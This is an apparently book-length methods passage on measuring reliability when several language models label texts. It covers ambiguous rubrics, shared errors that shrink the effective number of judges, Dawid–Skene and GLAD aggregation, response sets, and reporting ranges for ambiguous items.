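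There is some indirect evidence that concentrating on disputed labels helps. The researchers chose four starting labels from each of the high, medium and low disagreement groups. After the experts labelled utterances and gave their reasons, F1 rose by 0.27 in the high group, 0.05 in the medium group and 0.07 in the low group. However, the high group had more room to improve. It also included "none", which the models had chosen more often than any other label in the group, so part of the gain may have come from recognizing when no label applied.

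### Disputed cases that a new rule cannot settle

Models were less accurate on utterances they disagreed about. The researchers tested this by comparing the majority label of three models with the experts' labels on the 825 early utterances. Some of the relationship is arithmetic, because at most one of three different labels can match the experts' choice. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan relied on a similar link when they treated greater agreement among versions of their program as a sign of greater certainty about a word's label. High entropy can still help identify difficult items, but it doesn't show what makes them difficult.

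Some of the difficulty in the tutoring data may have come from the transcripts, which contained speech-recognition errors, badly divided utterances and passages that swapped the tutor's and student's names. The researchers left these errors in and did not count them. If models disagree because a student's answer appears under the tutor's name, no definition of "explaining a procedure" will help, and a rule based on that case could make the codebook worse. Experts should be able to mark a disputed item as faulty instead of explaining which label is correct.

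Experts may also disagree about the missing rule. In the labelling task, only one expert saw each utterance, so one person's reason could become a rule for everyone. Yet the experts had initially disagreed about 41% of the early utterances. Zhou and colleagues report that their kappa rose from 0.65 to 0.78 after they discussed their disagreements and clarified the definitions. If both experts reviewed some of the same disputed items, they would see which questions they still need to discuss before a model rewrites anything.

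*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Duolingo, a language-learning company, set rules for labelling what short sentences in 11 languages reveal about the speaker, such as gender, age or diet. The company's annotators had already labelled sentences under guidelines that left much to their judgment. For example, a sentence about driving suggests an adult speaker in some countries but not in those where teenagers may drive. GPT-4o summarized patterns in the existing labels, and language experts decided which should become rules. Under the new rules, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counted as evidence that the speaker was vegetarian.

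Annotators then relabelled a sample of sentences. A model had disagreed with the old labels on about two-thirds of them and agreed on the rest. For the speaker's gender, kappa between the old and new labels was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. The same broad definition had evidently led to different practices in different languages.

Four models also labelled sentences using prompts with and without the detailed rules. Removing the rules lowered F1 in 27 of 35 comparable cases. But for the label "serious", which covers sentences about subjects such as death, illness or crime, all three models with comparable results did better without the rules. So a more detailed rule can be hard for models to apply even when experts have approved it.

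### When models write the categories

The tutoring experts chose their labels before any model processed the data. Researchers who also have models create the categories let the models define more of the construct. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, propose a way to audit this choice. They gave eight models the same 15 workplace interviews on each of six topics and asked each model to write a codebook. The average number of codes ranged from 15 for GPT-4.1 to 25 for DeepSeek v4-pro. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8's codebook had separate codes for working hours and for protected time and recovery, while GPT-4.1's divided the subject into three broader codes.

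All eight models then applied the codebooks written by Claude Opus 4.8 to the full set of interviews. Alpha between models averaged about 0.69, compared with 0.78 to 0.91 between repeated runs of the same model. This comparison can reveal codes that models apply differently, but not distinctions that the codebook leaves out. If researchers want to know whether employees have enough time to recover from work, a codebook without a separate code for recovery may miss the answer even if every model applies it identically. Tamme and colleagues had no human analysis to compare with the models' codebooks, so their audit identifies distinctions that depend on the choice of model, and researchers still have to decide which ones their study needs.

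## Agreement between models on an ill-defined construct

Models can agree on an ill-defined rubric if they all interpret it in the same way, so checking for disagreement won't reveal the problem. Suppose the political-risk rubric doesn't specify whether a passing mention of an election counts as political risk. If five models all count it, they will agree on every such report, and the researcher will have no reason to notice that the rubric doesn't cover this case.

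Models can agree on an ill-defined construct because similar training has given them similar tendencies, because they respond to the same superficial feature of a text, or because the rubric's format makes their scores more alike.

Agreement also doesn't show which construct the models are measuring. In the earnings-call study, the seven models' sentiment scores correlated at 0.85 with one another but only 0.29 with a dictionary measure, which counts positive and negative words. Random noise in the models' scores can't explain such a wide gap. If their errors were independent, scores that correlate at 0.85 with each other could correlate at up to about 0.92 (the square root of 0.85) with a perfect measure of whatever they have in common. The dictionary can also be wrong, since it may count "loss" as negative in a sentence about avoiding one. But "sentiment" can mean how good the news is or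 how positively managers describe it, and the models may all be scoring the news. Human readers could check this by scoring some of the calls separately for each meaning.

### Errors that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. For 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

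*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. Its measure has the same form as kappa, but the chance term is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. The paper also found that models are lenient towards models that make similar mistakes. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

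Shared errors reduce the value of adding models. If each of k models has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, the variance of their average error is

σ² × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

With independent errors it would be σ²/k. The panel is therefore only as precise as a smaller number of independent models:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Five models with a correlation of r = 0.5 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent models. Ten would count as about 1.8, and no number could count as more than 1/r, which is 2.

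*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

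Treating every vote as separate evidence can also make a result look significant when it isn't. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used ten judges (five small models with two prompts each) to test whether one set of responses was better than another. They repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs from one part of a benchmark. A test that counted all 1,000 votes separately found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

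### When the reference label is disputed

All of these correlations define an error as a departure from a reference label. When people are almost evenly divided about an item, models that all choose the less popular reading count as making the same mistake, though their label may be defensible.

Some correlation also arises because some items are harder than others. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100 recorded for each item. Although the draws were independent, the panels were equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 people with uncorrelated errors, which implies an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. The models' correlations on the same three datasets were higher, at 0.33 to 0.39. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 models with uncorrelated errors. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the models'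 shared errors, but probably not most of them.

The problem is worse when the reference comes from only a few people. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. But if the researchers rated one résumé too harshly, every model's rating of it would seem too high, which would raise the correlation even if the models had nothing in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models that answered 568 forecasting questions. Here too, two models that give a 70% chance to an event that doesn't happen make the same error, even if 70% was the best possible estimate.

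The effective number is hardest to estimate for ill-defined constructs, where it matters most, because they have no undisputed labels. The best available substitute is to estimate r on clear items and use it as a rough guide to the rest.

### Choosing the models

Researchers who use disagreement between models to find ambiguous texts need to know how closely a panel's split matches the split among people. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the share of 32 models that chose each label with the share of people who did. The panel estimated the human shares with about the same squared error as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the dataset. Adding more models of the same sort would raise this to at most 4.0 people. A 32–0 vote is therefore not much better evidence that people would agree than the same answer from three or four people, who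 are too few to rule out a split.

Using models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check labels for online products, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's study the gap was only about 0.05, and keeping just the best model from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.9.

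Capability seems to matter more. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of responses.

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

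The three strong models from different developers were the most accurate panel but had the lowest effective number. Adding the small models to the six strong ones doubled the effective number, because the two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. The combined panel was still less accurate than the three strong models alone.

A higher effective number isn't always an improvement, because random answers raise it too. Adding a coin flip to the three strong models would lower the average correlation from 0.56 to 0.28 and raise the effective number from 1.41 to 2.17. For the same reason, a panel with weak models will disagree more often, but many of the disagreements will come from the weak models' mistakes rather than from gaps in the rubric. A panel of strong models will produce fewer false alarms but miss more of the gaps that those models all fill in the same way.

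Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the most accurate models in panels of five or seven with less accurate ones that made different errors. This raised the panels' diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved their accuracy. However, choosing the replacements required reference labels.

### Agreement about a surface feature

Models may also agree because they respond to something that often accompanies the construct, such as polished prose in a good business plan. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) call it an "Evaluation Illusion" when judges write detailed critiques but base their scores on such features. They had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score texts that 32 models had written for 100 tasks.

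The three judges ranked the 32 writing models almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.989, but their scores for single texts had a correlation of only 0.72. Both results are possible because averaging over 100 tasks removes much of the disagreement about single texts, and because the models' average scores ranged widely, from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10. So agreement about averages is weak evidence that the labels of individual texts are reliable.

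One text was a pitch to investors for a company offering private tutoring to schoolchildren in China, where a 2021 policy had banned tutoring for profit. Gemini gave it 9.9 and Claude 9.3, praising its formatting and professional tone. Song and colleagues then had the judges write down background information on the subject from memory and create a rubric before scoring. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT gave the pitch 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

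Across all the tasks, this procedure lowered the correlation between judges from 0.64 to 0.43 for texts by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 for texts by Qwen3-235B. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement came from surface features. The tutoring example fits that explanation, but the averages are less convincing, because the procedure also replaced a fixed checklist with rubrics that the judges generated. Different rubrics would lower agreement even if the judges had never relied on surface features. The study also had no human scores to show which method was more accurate.

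Comparing models with human labels may not expose the problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple programs to predict the preferred response in four public benchmarks from features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The programs were right about 55% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. They did best on MT-Bench, where the labels were people's votes. Either those people preferred longer or better formatted responses, or the better responses happened to have these features. Either way, a model could agree with people fairly often without assessing what a response says.

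### Agreement that comes from the rubric's format

Song and colleagues also tested how much agreement depends on sharing a rubric. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between judges was 0.24. It rose to 0.62 when all judges had to score content, style, structure, language and creativity but still wrote their own criteria for each. Song and colleagues attribute 62% of total agreement to the rubric's structure because the increase of 0.38 is 62% of the new correlation. Sharing the full rubric raised the average only slightly, to 0.63.

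They see this as a sign that agreement between judges is largely artificial. But judges with different rubrics may be measuring different things, and a shared rubric is meant to prevent that. The more worrying result is that the judges agreed about as well with five bare headings, and no definition of "creativity", as they did with a full rubric. A researcher could easily mistake a correlation of 0.62 for evidence that the headings were well defined. The test covered texts from only two models, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

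Models can agree on the wrong standard even with a clearer rubric. Han and Kim raised alpha for the news summaries by rewriting the disputed criteria, but the models' average scores agreed slightly less with the experts' scores (Kendall's tau of 0.494) than when they rewrote randomly chosen criteria (0.516).

### How shared errors raise reliability scores

Shared errors can also raise kappa. In the earlier example, two models agreed on five yeses and 85 noes and split on ten reports, for a kappa of 0.44. Suppose that both models also mistake ten reports about interest rates for reports about political risk. They now agree on 15 yeses and 75 noes. Raw agreement remains 90%, but chance agreement falls from 0.82 to 0.68, so kappa rises to 0.69. Alpha, which was below Krippendorff's minimum acceptable value of 0.667, also rises to 0.69.

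G has the same weakness, because its item component includes any errors the models share. The G of 0.970 for sentiment therefore doesn't show that the models ranked the calls correctly.

Errors by a single model can have this effect if they cluster. In another experiment in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked whether 180 short science answers, constructed so that the correct verdicts were known, contained each of ten points. KR-20, which measures how consistently the ten verdicts distinguish better answers from worse ones, was 0.523 for the correct verdicts and 0.522 for the model's, although 4.7% of the model's were wrong. Randomly scattered mistakes at the same error rates would have lowered it to about 0.470. The model's mistakes tended to fall in the same answers and nearly always credited them with points they lacked, so the inflated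 scores looked just like real differences in quality.

Where correct labels exist, calculating the same statistic from them shows what an error-free rater would score. In this case, it would have shown that 0.522 was a property of the answers and the checklist, not a measure of the model's accuracy. Repeating the task cannot replace this check, because a model can be consistent and still biased. In *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), two of 21 judges gave highly consistent answers on repeated runs while strongly favouring responses in a particular position.

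### Planting a change in the construct

A more direct test is to change the quality the rubric is meant to measure and check whether the scores change too. Chen and colleagues did this with scientific claims, asking whether each went further than its evidence. Some of their edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, or made it more certain by removing "may". Others changed only the formatting, word order or level of formality. Three people, who didn't know which version had been edited, judged whether each edit had changed the claim itself.

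Seven models then graded the sentences. Irrelevant edits left their verdicts unchanged 94.5% of the time, but real changes altered the verdict only 31.9% of the time. The first figure is high partly because Chen and colleagues set each model's cut-off so that at least 90% of irrelevant edits made no difference. A looser cut-off would have detected more real changes but caused more false alarms. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, still missed 44% of the real changes. The models detected 38% of the edits that widened a claim and 26% of those that made it more certain. Most of the seven were small or inexpensive, so stronger models may do better.

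Two models with the average sensitivity of 31.9% would agree on about 57% of the real changes even if their misses were unrelated. In more than four fifths of those agreements, both models would have missed the change. If they tended to miss the same changes, they would agree even more often.

The people's answers also exposed a gap in the instructions, which didn't say whether adding detail changes a claim. Chen and colleagues intended some edits to add detail without changing the claim, such as a phrase identifying something more precisely. In one batch of 46, one person thought 32 of the edits changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. Chen and colleagues therefore excluded these edits.

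For political risk, a researcher could take a report that mentions tariffs in passing and add a sentence saying the tariffs will halve the company's profits. Risk scores should rise after this edit and stay the same if the researcher only reorders the paragraphs.

This shows whether the models respond to political risk, but not whether they are all filling the same gap in the rubric. To test that, the researcher can write two versions of the missing rule, one that counts passing mentions and one that doesn't, and have the models label the same reports under each. If the labels stay the same under the first version and change under the second, the models had been counting passing mentions without being told to. The researcher can then decide whether that was the intended rule.

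## Combining labels when agreement is low

After revising the rubric and labelling every text with several models, a researcher still needs a single label for each text. The simplest way to get one is a majority vote, or the median if the labels are scores. Camuffo and colleagues use these as defaults. If the kappa between models is below 0.6, they advise switching to a method that estimates how reliable each model is, such as Dawid–Skene or GLAD.

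These methods can improve on a majority vote when some models make more mistakes than others. But when models disagree because the rubric allows two readings, the methods can pick one reading and assign it near certainty.

### How Dawid–Skene and GLAD weight raters

A majority vote gives a careless model as much influence as a careful one. Dawid and Skene's method, published in 1979, estimates each rater's error rates without any correct labels to check against. For yes-or-no labels, it works as follows:

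1. Take the majority vote on each text as its provisional true label.
2. For each rater, calculate how often it answers yes to texts whose provisional label is yes, and how often it answers yes to those whose provisional label is no.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each text's true label is yes.
4. Recalculate the rates from these probabilities. A text with an 80% probability of yes now counts as 0.8 of a yes and 0.2 of a no.
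5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the results stop changing.

If s is the estimated share of texts whose true label is yes, the probability in step 3 is

P(yes | labels) = s × Π P(label | yes) / [s × Π P(label | yes) + (1 − s) × Π P(label | no)]

where Π means multiplying over all the raters. Suppose half of the texts are truly yes, one model is right 95% of the time, and two others are right 60% of the time. If the accurate model answers yes and the other two answer no, the yes side is proportional to 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 and the no side to 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of yes is 0.152 / 0.170, or 89%, so the accurate model overrules the majority.

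Because the method estimates separate rates for yes and no, it can also allow for leniency. For example, a lenient model might answer yes to 95% of the items whose true label is yes, but also to 40% of those whose true label is no. A yes from this model multiplies the odds that the true label is yes by only 2.4 (0.95/0.40), while a no divides them by 12 (0.60/0.05).

GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, adds a difficulty for each text. In its basic version,

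P(rater is correct) = 1 / (1 + exp[−ability × ease])

In GLAD, a rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a text with an ease of 1, but only 55% of the time when the ease is 0.1. Mistakes on texts that most raters find hard therefore lower a good rater's estimated ability less than mistakes on easy texts do. But GLAD gives each rater a single ability for both labels, so it can't represent a language model that errs mainly by answering yes.

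Both methods assume that every text has one true label and that, given that label (and, for GLAD, the text's difficulty), raters make mistakes independently of one another. Under the second assumption, if yes and no were equally likely beforehand, five models that are each right 80% of the time and all answer yes would give odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of yes. If the five were copies of one model, the odds would be only 4 to 1. Real models fall between these extremes, and the effective number of raters in a panel is often much smaller than the number of models.

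### Two readings and five models

Suppose five models label 100 company reports for political risk, and the rubric doesn't specify whether a passing mention of an election or a tariff counts. Three inclusive models count passing mentions, and two strict models don't. All five answer yes to 10 reports and no to 60. The other 30 contain only passing mentions, so the inclusive models answer yes and the strict models answer no. The average kappa between pairs of models is 0.57, so Camuffo and colleagues' rule is to combine the labels with Dawid–Skene or GLAD.

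The majority vote is yes for 40 reports and no for 60. Against those provisional labels, the inclusive models are right on all 100 reports. The strict models are right on 70 and find only 10 of the 40 supposed yeses. Dawid–Skene then uses these rates to re-estimate the labels of the 30 disputed reports. By the provisional labels, no inclusive model ever answered yes when the label was no, while each strict model missed 30 yeses. Dawid–Skene therefore gives each disputed report a probability of yes above 99.99%, even with one imaginary case added to every count so that no error rate is exactly zero. Repeating the steps doesn't change the labels.

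The method started with a vote of three to two and treated the two minority votes as evidence that the models casting them were unreliable. It used no new evidence about what political risk means. If the researcher added two more strict models, the vote on the disputed reports would be four to three for no, and the method would give the opposite answer with almost as much confidence.

It would give the same result if the two strict models had overlooked the passages about elections and tariffs. The result would then be right, because the rubric counted passing mentions. The labels are identical in both cases, so no calculation based only on them can distinguish strict models that read carefully from ones that missed passages. The researcher has to diagnose the cause of the disagreement before weighting the models.

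GLAD might produce less certain labels for these reports, since it can treat them as difficult. But it would still treat each report as having one true label that raters struggle to find, when both labels are defensible until someone completes the rubric.

Comparing predicted with observed agreement can at least reveal that the independence assumption has failed. According to the fitted error rates, each strict model misses 75% of the true yeses. If their misses were independent, the two models would give the same label to about 25 of the 40 supposed yeses (0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%), but they give the same label to all 40. Agreement so far above the prediction shows that the two models share an interpretation or a systematic error, and the researcher should read the disputed texts to find out which.

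A kappa reveals little about this, as a real case shows. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), six models checked 624 pairs of a claim and its cited web source, judging separately whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. One claim described the Taylor series in calculus as a finite sum and cited a textbook that defines it as infinite. The source was relevant, but it contradicted the claim.

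The models split on 263 (42%) of the relevance decisions. Leung and colleagues report that the models disagreed most often when a source was on topic but contradicted the claim, because the relevance criterion didn't explicitly separate relevance from factual support. Yet the average kappa between pairs of models was 0.62, just high enough for a majority vote under the protocol of Camuffo and colleagues, so the protocol would not have prompted anyone to look for this gap in the criterion.

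A human reviewer decided the disputed cases. The individual models matched the reviewer's relevance labels between 38% and 85% of the time. Because the criterion was unclear, the 85% score may show only that the model's labels fit the reviewer's interpretation of it. Adding a sentence to the criterion about sources that contradict a claim would be a better first step than giving that model the most weight.

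### Matching the remedy to the cause

Averaging repeated runs is the right way to reduce noise. Camuffo and colleagues first combine a model's runs under each prompt, then its prompts, and then the models, so that a model with more runs doesn't get more votes. The majority of five runs will match a model's usual answer about 97% of the time if the model gives that answer in 85% of runs, but only 59% of the time if it gives it in 55% of runs. Near-ties like the second case should go to a person, because more runs would mostly show which side of 50% the model is on.

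A model's stated probability for each label can't replace repeated runs. When Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same request 100 times, the probability it assigned to choosing business A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92.

When models differ in leniency, their score levels need adjusting. For numerical scores, subtracting each model's average and dividing by its standard deviation is enough if a study only ranks texts and so depends on G rather than Phi. But the adjusted scores no longer have a meaningful zero or maximum, so a researcher who needs the actual levels has to align each model's scale with human scores on a set of texts. All the models must also score the same texts, since otherwise the adjustment could remove a real difference between riskier and safer companies.

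If models have different reward profiles, the researcher should choose the weights openly and apply them to separate scores for each criterion. In *JudgeProfile*, reweighting models' attribute readings improved their decisions, but the reweighting relied on reference labels. A study without such labels has to justify its weights from the construct. It should also request the criterion scores the same way throughout, because the method can affect them. Camuffo and colleagues had GPT-4o score a business summary on ten criteria, in one request or in ten separate ones, with 30 runs of each. Its scores for the summary's structure differed by about 15 points out of 100 between the two methods.

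Models that can't do the task should be left out rather than given a low weight. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends excluding any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another. This comparison is most informative on texts that careful people label the same way, and it should be made separately for each criterion. In the citation study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest F1 score of eight models for relevance (0.70) but the second highest for factual support (0.73), though the differences on factual support were within the margin of error. A single reliability weight for both criteria would have misrepresented the model's performance.

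When the rubric is ambiguous, the researcher should revise it before combining any labels. Dawid–Skene and GLAD are most useful when the rubric is clear, the models are competent, and their remaining mistakes are mostly unrelated to one another.

### Keeping the uncertainty in the score

Both a majority vote and the usual form of Dawid–Skene end with one label per text, which hides how close the decision was. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, keep the probabilities instead. They developed the method to compare AI systems using people's ratings of their responses, and suggest that it would also work with models as raters. It estimates error rates in the same way as Dawid–Skene, then gives each response

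credit = Σ P(level) × value of that level

Suppose a correct response is worth 1 point, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. If a response has a 50% probability of being correct, 30% of being partly correct and 20% of being wrong, its credit is 0.50 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65. Choosing the most likely level would give it the full point. A system's score is the average credit of its responses.

The aim is a ranking that doesn't depend on which raters happened to take part. Bonagiri and colleagues test this by ranking the systems with all the raters, ranking them again with a random subset, and measuring the correlation between the two rankings. They compared the three methods on existing collections of human ratings:

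| Ratings | All raters of an item agree | Stability of the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences between six chatbots (65 raters) | 16.6% | Highest with *STABLEVAL*, lowest with majority vote |
| Abuse in conversations with two chatbots (8 raters) | 78.4% | Perfect with all three methods |

On a small collection of medical summaries, *STABLEVAL*'s rankings varied slightly more than those of the other two methods, so its advantage seems to depend on having many raters who disagree a lot. In simulations with known correct labels, ordinary Dawid–Skene had the smallest error and *STABLEVAL* came second, ahead of majority vote. Majority vote did particularly badly when up to 40% of the simulated raters were adversarial. But every simulated item had a true quality level, so the simulations couldn't test what happens when the rubric leaves that level open.

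Keeping the probabilities doesn't help with the five models and two readings. Each disputed report has a probability of yes above 99.99%, so it earns almost full credit, and the estimated share of reports with political risk is 40%. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that, with enough items, the choice of raters will stop affecting the scores. But this result assumes that the statistical model is correct, including that errors are independent, and they warn that shared training can break that independence. Of the ten panels of three that can be drawn from the five models, seven have an inclusive majority and would put the share at 40%. The other three have a strict majority and would put it at 10%, and labelling more reports would not close this gap.

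### Letting raters accept more than one label

Asking each rater for a single label also discards information before any method combines the labels. Suppose 60% of raters label a text toxic and 40% label it not toxic. Each rater may think that only their own label is defensible, or every rater may think that both labels are, and 60% happened to choose "toxic". The votes are identical, but the raters disagree in the first case and agree that the text is ambiguous in the second.

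Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose asking raters to mark every label that could reasonably apply, which they call a response set. For a yes-or-no question, the possible sets are "yes", "no" and "both". A text's result is then the share of raters who accept each label:

| | Accept "toxic" | Accept "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|
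| Each rater accepts one label | 60% | 40% |
| Every rater accepts both labels | 100% | 100% |

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model of how raters choose, the response sets can be recovered from single-label votes only if the task is fully specified, meaning that its instructions tell raters what to do when more than one label seems right. A "maybe" option would fully specify a yes-or-no question if the instructions told raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Without that instruction, some raters might choose "maybe" because they were unsure, had lost interest or thought the text was mildly toxic.

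The difference can affect which model a researcher chooses. Guerdan and colleagues compared commercial models with human ratings on 11 tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual accuracy. On toxicity, the model that agreed best with people's single labels was about 30% less consistent with decisions based on people's response sets than the top model on that measure. The top model had ranked near the bottom on single labels. People and models evidently resolved doubtful cases differently when they had to pick one answer, which made a model look worse even when either answer was acceptable.

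Response sets also let whoever uses the labels make the final decision, so it does not have to depend on how raters happened to choose between labels that both seemed reasonable. A moderator who wants to protect users might remove every comment that could reasonably be called toxic, while a researcher studying the most hostile comments might include only those that could not reasonably be called non-toxic.

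For the 30 disputed reports, a researcher could ask the five models to mark every label that the rubric permits. If all five marked both labels, the gap in the rubric would be obvious. But each model may still apply only its own reading, and then the response sets would show the same conflict as the single labels. The study's main evidence concerns how to check models against people, so it doesn't show that models reliably identify alternative readings. It would be safer to collect response sets from a few careful people as well.

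### A range instead of a single figure

Some texts will remain ambiguous after the researcher has revised the rubric. Nakamura, Tan and Yean propose reporting the range of results that these texts allow. For a share of yes labels, the lower end counts every ambiguous text as no and the upper end counts every one as yes:

lower end = clear yeses / N

upper end = (clear yeses + ambiguous texts) / N

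Suppose that 300 of 1,000 reports clearly discuss political risk, 500 clearly don't, and 200 are ambiguous. The share that discuss political risk is then between 30% and 50%. If a majority vote labelled 120 of the ambiguous reports yes, the share would be 42%, which looks more precise but depends on how the chosen models tend to label such reports. The range comes from the definition, not from sampling, so unlike a confidence interval it would still be 20 points wide if the researcher had labelled every report in existence.

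To find the 200 ambiguous reports, someone would have to read all 1,000. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use disagreement between models as a first estimate and correct it with a random sample that people review. For each text,

corrected ambiguity = model estimate + (R / probability of review) × (human judgment − model estimate)

R is 1 if a person reviewed the text and 0 if not. The model estimate and the human judgment are 1 for an ambiguous text and 0 for a clear one.

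Suppose the models' disagreement flags 150 of the 1,000 reports as ambiguous. Of the other 850, the majority vote labels 330 yes and 520 no, which gives a range of 33% to 48%. Experts then review a random sample of 100 reports. They confirm all the flags in the sample but find five more ambiguous reports that the models had agreed on, three labelled yes and two labelled no. Each reviewed report stands for ten, so the correction adds 50 ambiguous reports and removes 30 from the clear yeses. That leaves 300 clear yeses and 200 ambiguous reports, so the range becomes 30% to 50%.

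The sample has to be random, because experts who reviewed only the disputed reports would miss any gap that all the models had filled in the same way. The sample also limits how precise the corrected range can be. Finding three or seven extra ambiguous reports instead of five would make the range 18 or 22 points wide, so each end needs its own margin of error.

Nakamura and colleagues advise reviewers to call a text ambiguous whenever they can't rule out a defensible alternative. Calling a clear text ambiguous only makes the range wider than necessary, but missing an ambiguous one can make it too narrow. The simple formulas assume that clear texts are labeled correctly, but a more general version lets reviewers correct those labels.

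### How label errors affect later analysis

Researchers often use labels to test whether one thing is related to another, such as whether exporters face more political risk than companies that sell only at home. In such tests, the pattern of errors matters more than their number. Suppose that political risk appears in 20% of reports from each group, and that a model makes no mistakes on the domestic companies but mistakes harmless remarks about tariffs for political risk in 10% of the exporters' reports. If the groups are the same size, the model is 95% accurate overall, yet it finds political risk in 30% of exporters' reports and 20% of the others, a difference due entirely to its errors.

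Random errors do less harm. Suppose the true shares are 30% and 20%, and a model gives the wrong label to 5% of reports regardless of their content or group. The measured shares would be 32% and 23%, so the difference would shrink from ten points to nine but would not change direction.

Camuffo and colleagues draw on Ludwig and colleagues (2025), who show that a regression using model labels gives biased estimates when the labeling errors are related to the other variables. Camuffo and colleagues add that even a model with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias". That is an overstatement for a comparison of two equal groups, where mislabeling 5% of cases can change the difference by at most ten percentage points. But many effects in social science are smaller than that, so the errors could still create a false effect or reverse the direction of a real one.

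A majority vote or Dawid–Skene won't remove this bias if the models share it. The inclusive models in the earlier example would find more political risk among exporters simply because exporters mention tariffs more often, and Dawid–Skene would label those mentions "yes" with near certainty.

Expert labels for a random sample from each group can correct the bias if the texts are clear. If experts review 100 of the exporters' reports and find ten with a false yes and no other errors, the researcher can subtract ten percentage points from the exporters' share. Camuffo and colleagues say that a sample of 5% to 10% of the texts is typically enough. They also report Ludwig and colleagues' finding that combining a sample of expert labels with model labels can give more precise estimates than the expert labels alone.

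The precision of the correction depends mainly on how many texts experts review, not on what percentage of the collection they review. If experts review 100 reports and the error rate is 10%, its 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. If they review 20 reports, which is 5% of a collection of 400, the margin is about 13 points.

This correction treats the experts' labels as true, so it doesn't solve the problem of ambiguous texts. Nakamura and colleagues extend their range to regressions for this purpose. In an ordinary linear regression, an estimated coefficient is a weighted sum of the labels:

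coefficient = Σ wᵢ × labelᵢ

The weights depend on the other variables, such as which country a speech came from. To find the lowest possible coefficient, the researcher labels the ambiguous texts "no" where the weight is positive and "yes" where it is negative. Reversing those labels gives the highest possible coefficient.

Nakamura and colleagues applied this to the study of which countries present climate change as a security issue. The three researchers reviewed a random 200 of about 4,500 passages from speeches, and one of them made the final decision on every passage that they disagreed about or that any of them found ambiguous. They classified 24 of the 200 as ambiguous. Seven open-weight models labelled the full collection. Using the models' majority vote, or correcting it with the human labels, gave fairly precise coefficients. The range that allowed for ambiguous passages was much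 wider, and the researchers found that defensible changes to the labels could reverse a coefficient's sign.

These ranges can be wider than the ambiguity justifies. Suppose that 10% of passages from island states and 10% from other countries clearly present climate change as a security issue. Another 20% of the island states' passages and 10% of the other countries' passages are ambiguous, all because the rubric doesn't specify whether describing a threat to survival is enough.

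| How the ambiguous passages count | Island states | Other countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All no | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| All yes | 30% | 20% | +10 points |
| Islands' no, others' yes | 10% | 20% | −10 points |
| Islands' yes, others' no | 30% | 10% | +20 points |

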